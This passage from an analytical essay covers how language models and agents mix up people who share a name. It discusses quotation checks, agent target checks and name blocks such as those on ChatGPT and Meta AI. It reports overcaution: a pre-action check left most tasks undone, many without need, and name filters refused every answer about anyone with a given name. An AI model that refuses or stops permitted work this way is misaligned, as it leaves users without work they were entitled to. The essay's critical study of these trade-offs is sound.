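People who can't retrain a model can still change the text it works with. One sensible rule is to give each statement a single subject. In Bogdan and Lindsey's tests with sentences about Alice, Bob and food, most models were nearly perfect when each person had a separate sentence, but many struggled when one sentence combined them. The test sentences were very short and artificial, so it is unclear how much the rule would help with a court report or a news article.

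Splitting sentences also has a risk. To split "Anna met Berit before she was arrested," a person or model has to decide which woman was arrested. If a model chooses wrongly, it replaces an ambiguous sentence with a clear but false claim that the other woman was arrested.

A second rule is to repeat the full name instead of writing "he" or "the company", or to repeat a description if two people share the name. The evidence is indirect. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and calendars. In one task, the calendar had four meetings called "Weekly Sync". The user first asked for the customer-facing one, then said "Reschedule that meeting to 4pm" and never repeated "customer-facing".

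Agents that had started with the right target later acted on a different one in 18% of these multi-step tasks. In tasks with at least three actions, 3% of the first two actions had the wrong target, compared with 28% of third actions. Forgetting may not explain the whole increase, because the third action sometimes concerned someone new, such as the owner of a customer account. Repeating the full description each time might solve the problem, but the researchers didn't test this.

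The third rule concerns retrieved documents. A search program often cuts pages into short passages, and a passage may say only "She was convicted of forgery in 2011." A developer could add identifying details to each passage before the model reads it:

"Anna Berg (art dealer, born 1970, record 2041) was convicted of forgery in 2011."

If another Anna Berg is a surgeon with record 3107, the labels show that there are two women, but they don't guarantee that the model will keep them apart. Chiang and Lee's models were given titles with labels such as "(swimmer)" and still merged the people. A stricter method would be to sort the passages by record number and give the model only those about one person. The model then couldn't take a namesake's conviction from another passage, although it might still add one from memory.

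This last piece of advice is an inference from how the errors arise, and no direct test supports it. It also depends on the record numbers being assigned correctly. If the forger's conviction is filed under the surgeon's number, 3107, the model will attribute the conviction to the surgeon, and its citation will match the record.

### Checking who said the words

It is easy to check the wrong thing about a quotation. Suppose a page contains this invented passage:

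"Anna Berg presented the report. Ben Holm, who chairs the hospital board, called it 'a good start'."

An assistant cites the page and writes that Anna Berg called the report "a good start".

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the quoted words appear on the page? | Yes |
| Does the named speaker appear on the page? | Yes |
| Does the page credit the words to that speaker? | No, to Ben Holm |

A program that searches for the words will accept this answer, even if it also searches for the name. ChatGPT's misattributed quotation about Ukraine's minerals deal had the same problem.

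A proper check takes a few more steps:

1. Find the quotation in the source and compare the wording, including anything the answer left out.
2. Read back to the nearest named speaker, and work out whom any "he" or "she" refers to.
3. Check whether that person is speaking or is repeating someone else's words.
4. Compare this person with the one in the answer, since two different people can have the same name.

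The check can still fail if the source is wrong, so an important quotation should be checked against a recording or an official transcript. If the assistant wrote the quotation from memory, someone has to find a source first.

A model could do these steps, but step 2 is itself a binding task, so the checker can make the same mistake as the assistant. How often it does so probably depends on the text. The models that Berman and colleagues tested were nearly perfect when the quotation stood next to its author's name. In the transcripts of council meetings, Gemini gave about 11% of the speakers a name that apparently belonged to someone else. Neither study tested a quotation checker, so these figures only suggest that automatic checking would work better on a tidy news article than on the transcript of a long meeting.

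### Stopping an action until the target is clear

A reader has a chance to notice a wrong name in an answer, but not when an agent emails a contract to the wrong Alex. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested for this kind of error with 60 office tasks, such as "email Alex about the launch". Five models from Amazon, Anthropic and Meta tried every task with each of six methods, for 300 runs per method.

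No model chose the wrong tool: models chose the email tool to send an email and the rescheduling tool to move a meeting. All the errors were in choosing whom or what to act on.

| Method | Right target | Wrong target | Left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Retrieve a list of candidates first | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Show only tools related to the request | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
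| Show only tools needed for the next step | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Check the target before acting | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Check the target and require evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

Retrieving candidates made no difference, even though each came with a unique identifier and details such as an email address. This doesn't isolate the effect of identifiers, because the agents that acted directly also received the records. But it shows that a list of possible targets doesn't help an agent much if it has to pick one regardless.

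The check works like a gate between choosing an action and carrying it out. For each person or thing in the request, the agent compares the possible matches. It may act only if the best match is good enough and clearly better than the next one:

score of best match > τ, and score of best match − score of second-best match > δ

In a made-up example, the agent gives Alex Chen a score of 0.60 and Alex Kumar 0.55, with τ set to 0.50 and δ to 0.20. The best match passes the first condition but not the second, so the agent should ask which Alex the user means. In the experiment, the models were told in the prompt to make this comparison, and no separate program calculated scores. The stricter version also requires the agent to record its evidence for choosing a target.

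#### The tasks left undone

Both versions of the check eliminated wrong targets, but by stopping most runs. The paper's percentages imply that, with the simpler check, the agents completed 95 of 300 runs and stopped in the other 205. Only 25 of those 205 involved an ambiguous request, meaning that neither the request nor the records showed whom or what the user meant. In the other 180, stopping was unnecessary because the agent had enough information to identify the target.

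Acting directly produced 222 correct actions and 78 wrong ones. The check therefore prevented all 78 wrong actions, but also 127 correct ones. That could be a good trade when the action is deleting a customer's account and a bad one when it is opening a document.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that the check led to no unnecessary questions, but they counted a question as unnecessary only if the task had just one plausible target. In several other kinds of task, such as choosing between versions of a document, direct action never went wrong. These tasks and the unambiguous ones make up 170 of the 300 runs. The simpler check allowed only 95 actions in total, so it must have stopped at least 75 of those 170.

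#### How far the test favours the check

The agents that acted directly had to choose a target, so they were almost certain to fail the truly ambiguous tasks, where any action counted as wrong. Those tasks account for 25 of the 78 errors. Another 40 come from eight tasks about meetings and dates, which all five models got wrong. These eight may be hard, or their requests may have been less clear than the researchers thought, since every model picked a target that differed from the official answer. Without these two groups, these agents made errors in 13 of 235 runs, or about 6%.

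The check also used better information than many real agents would have. The records were tidy, and the right target was always among them unless the request was ambiguous. Suppose the user means an Alex who isn't in the address book, and the only Alex listed works for a competitor. The agent finds one excellent match and no close alternative, so the check lets the email go to the wrong Alex.

A fairer comparison would give the agents in both groups permission to ask. The later study of multi-step tasks did this, but agents without any extra check still took 571 wrong actions in 320 runs where the right response was always to ask. Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, tested a similar ability on 1,749 examples and found that all the models except Claude had trouble recognising that information or a tool was missing. Letting the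 models ask a person for help improved their results on vague requests. This is a reason to make an agent compare the candidates explicitly, even if the 0% in the table overstates the check's benefit.

#### Remembering the target or checking it again

In a task with several steps, an agent can store the first target's identifier and reuse it, which Suresh Babu and Indukuri call an entity lock. The lock stopped agents from drifting to another target, but it also preserves any mistake made at the start. When the researchers planted a wrong target at the beginning of 1,280 runs with eight models, agents took 2,746 wrong actions with the lock and 907 without it, because agents without the lock often noticed the mistake.

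Some of this increase was inevitable, because the researchers had set the lock to the wrong target. Whether a lock is worthwhile depends on how often the first identification is wrong. In these tests, the lock added about 1.4 wrong actions to each run that started with the wrong target. If each case of drift leads to one wrong action, it prevented about 0.18 in each run that started with the right one. By that rough estimate, the lock does more harm than good once more than about one run in nine starts with the wrong target.

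The researchers also tried a second check before each action. A separate model saw only the original request and the list of candidates, not the agent's choice, and chose a target itself. Even with Amazon's small Nova Micro as the second model, wrong actions fell 79%, from 907 to 189.

Rereading the original request appeared to reduce wrong actions with little effort, but it didn't help the agents finish more work. The share of tasks with every step right fell slightly, from 29.2% to 25.2%, and the number of unnecessary questions rose from 743 to 2,056. Some wrong actions may have disappeared only because the agents asked a question instead. The researchers note that asking can be reasonable when the planted record contradicts the request, so "unnecessary" may be too harsh.

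### Corrections and blocked names

A company can try to correct a false statement when somebody complains, but it can't edit a model's weights the way a newspaper edits an article. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, reports that OpenAI admitted it couldn't correct wrong information about a person. noyb filed a complaint under EU data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate.

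A later version of a model may stop making a particular mistake, as Brian Hood reported. In another case, ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, that he had murdered two of his sons, while correctly giving his home town and the number and sex of his children. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, OpenAI has since updated the model, but noyb is still pursuing a complaint. A model that answers the original question correctly may still make the mistake when the question is worded differently.

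#### Names that ChatGPT wouldn't produce

Companies have also blocked names. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever certain names came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The name David Mayer had the same effect until OpenAI lifted that block.

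Hood and Turley had complained about false accusations, and Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about getting ChatGPT's data on him deleted. The reasons for blocking the other names are less clear. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* notes that Zittrain had neither threatened to sue nor asked to be blocked, and that nobody seemed to know why Faber was blocked. Mark Walters wasn't blocked, even though he was suing OpenAI.

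The names still worked in the version of ChatGPT's model that OpenAI sells to developers, so the block was a filter on ChatGPT's output. Whatever the model had learned about these people remained in its weights. The filter hid true statements as well as false ones, so ChatGPT could no longer falsely call Hood a criminal or say that he had reported the crime.

A name filter also affects everyone else with the same name, so in a way it repeats the mistake it is supposed to prevent by treating them all as one person. Ars Technica points out that a teacher with a student called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. One user showed that a picture containing the name in faint letters was enough to stop a conversation, and a website could in principle keep ChatGPT away by including a blocked name.

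OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. Techdirt suggests the flag may have stemmed from an earlier mix-up, in which terrorist watch lists confused a theatre historian named David Mayer with a Chechen member of ISIS who sometimes used that name. If this guess is right, a measure meant to protect one David Mayer from being confused with a namesake stopped ChatGPT from talking about anyone with that name.

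After OpenAI removed the block, Entrepreneur asked ChatGPT about David Mayer. ChatGPT replied that several people have this name and asked for more details. This is better than the block because it keeps the namesakes apart without blocking answers about any of them. However, the user has to send one more message, and the approach works only if the model detects that the name is ambiguous.

#### Meta's block on Robby Starbuck

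Robert "Robby" Starbuck, the activist who is suing Google, earlier sued Meta over its AI's false statements that he took part in the Capitol riot. These may not be binding errors, because it isn't known whether Meta AI took them from facts about a particular person. His complaint, *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), is still useful because it follows one correction for almost nine months, though its details are allegations.

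Starbuck says he alerted Meta on 5 August 2024, the day he learned of the statements. On 23 August, Meta's lawyer said the company had made improvements and considered the matter closed. In December, Meta AI told a relative and a colleague of his that he had been at the riot. Meta later stopped the written version from answering any questions about him, and by April 2025 its reply was "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now."

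The block was easy to get around by accident. Starbuck asked Meta AI who got credit for changing diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. It gave his name, and its next answer included the claim that he had been involved in the riot. The voice feature on Meta's apps apparently had no such block. According to Starbuck, it repeated the accusation and added that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct.

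He also argues that the refusals harmed him, because users would wonder what he had done to get his name banned. That seems plausible, though the complaint doesn't show that any user thought so.

Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, apologised that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem" (Parvini, 2025, *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*). Starbuck and Meta later settled, and Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* reports that Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and made-up information in its models.

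To check whether a correction has worked, a company should therefore ask about the person by name, by description, and through every product that uses the model. If the accusation belongs to someone else, the company should ask about that person too, because the model may have stopped connecting the crime with anyone instead of connecting it with the right person. It should also ask about a few other people with the same name, who haven't complained but have the most to lose from a careless fix.
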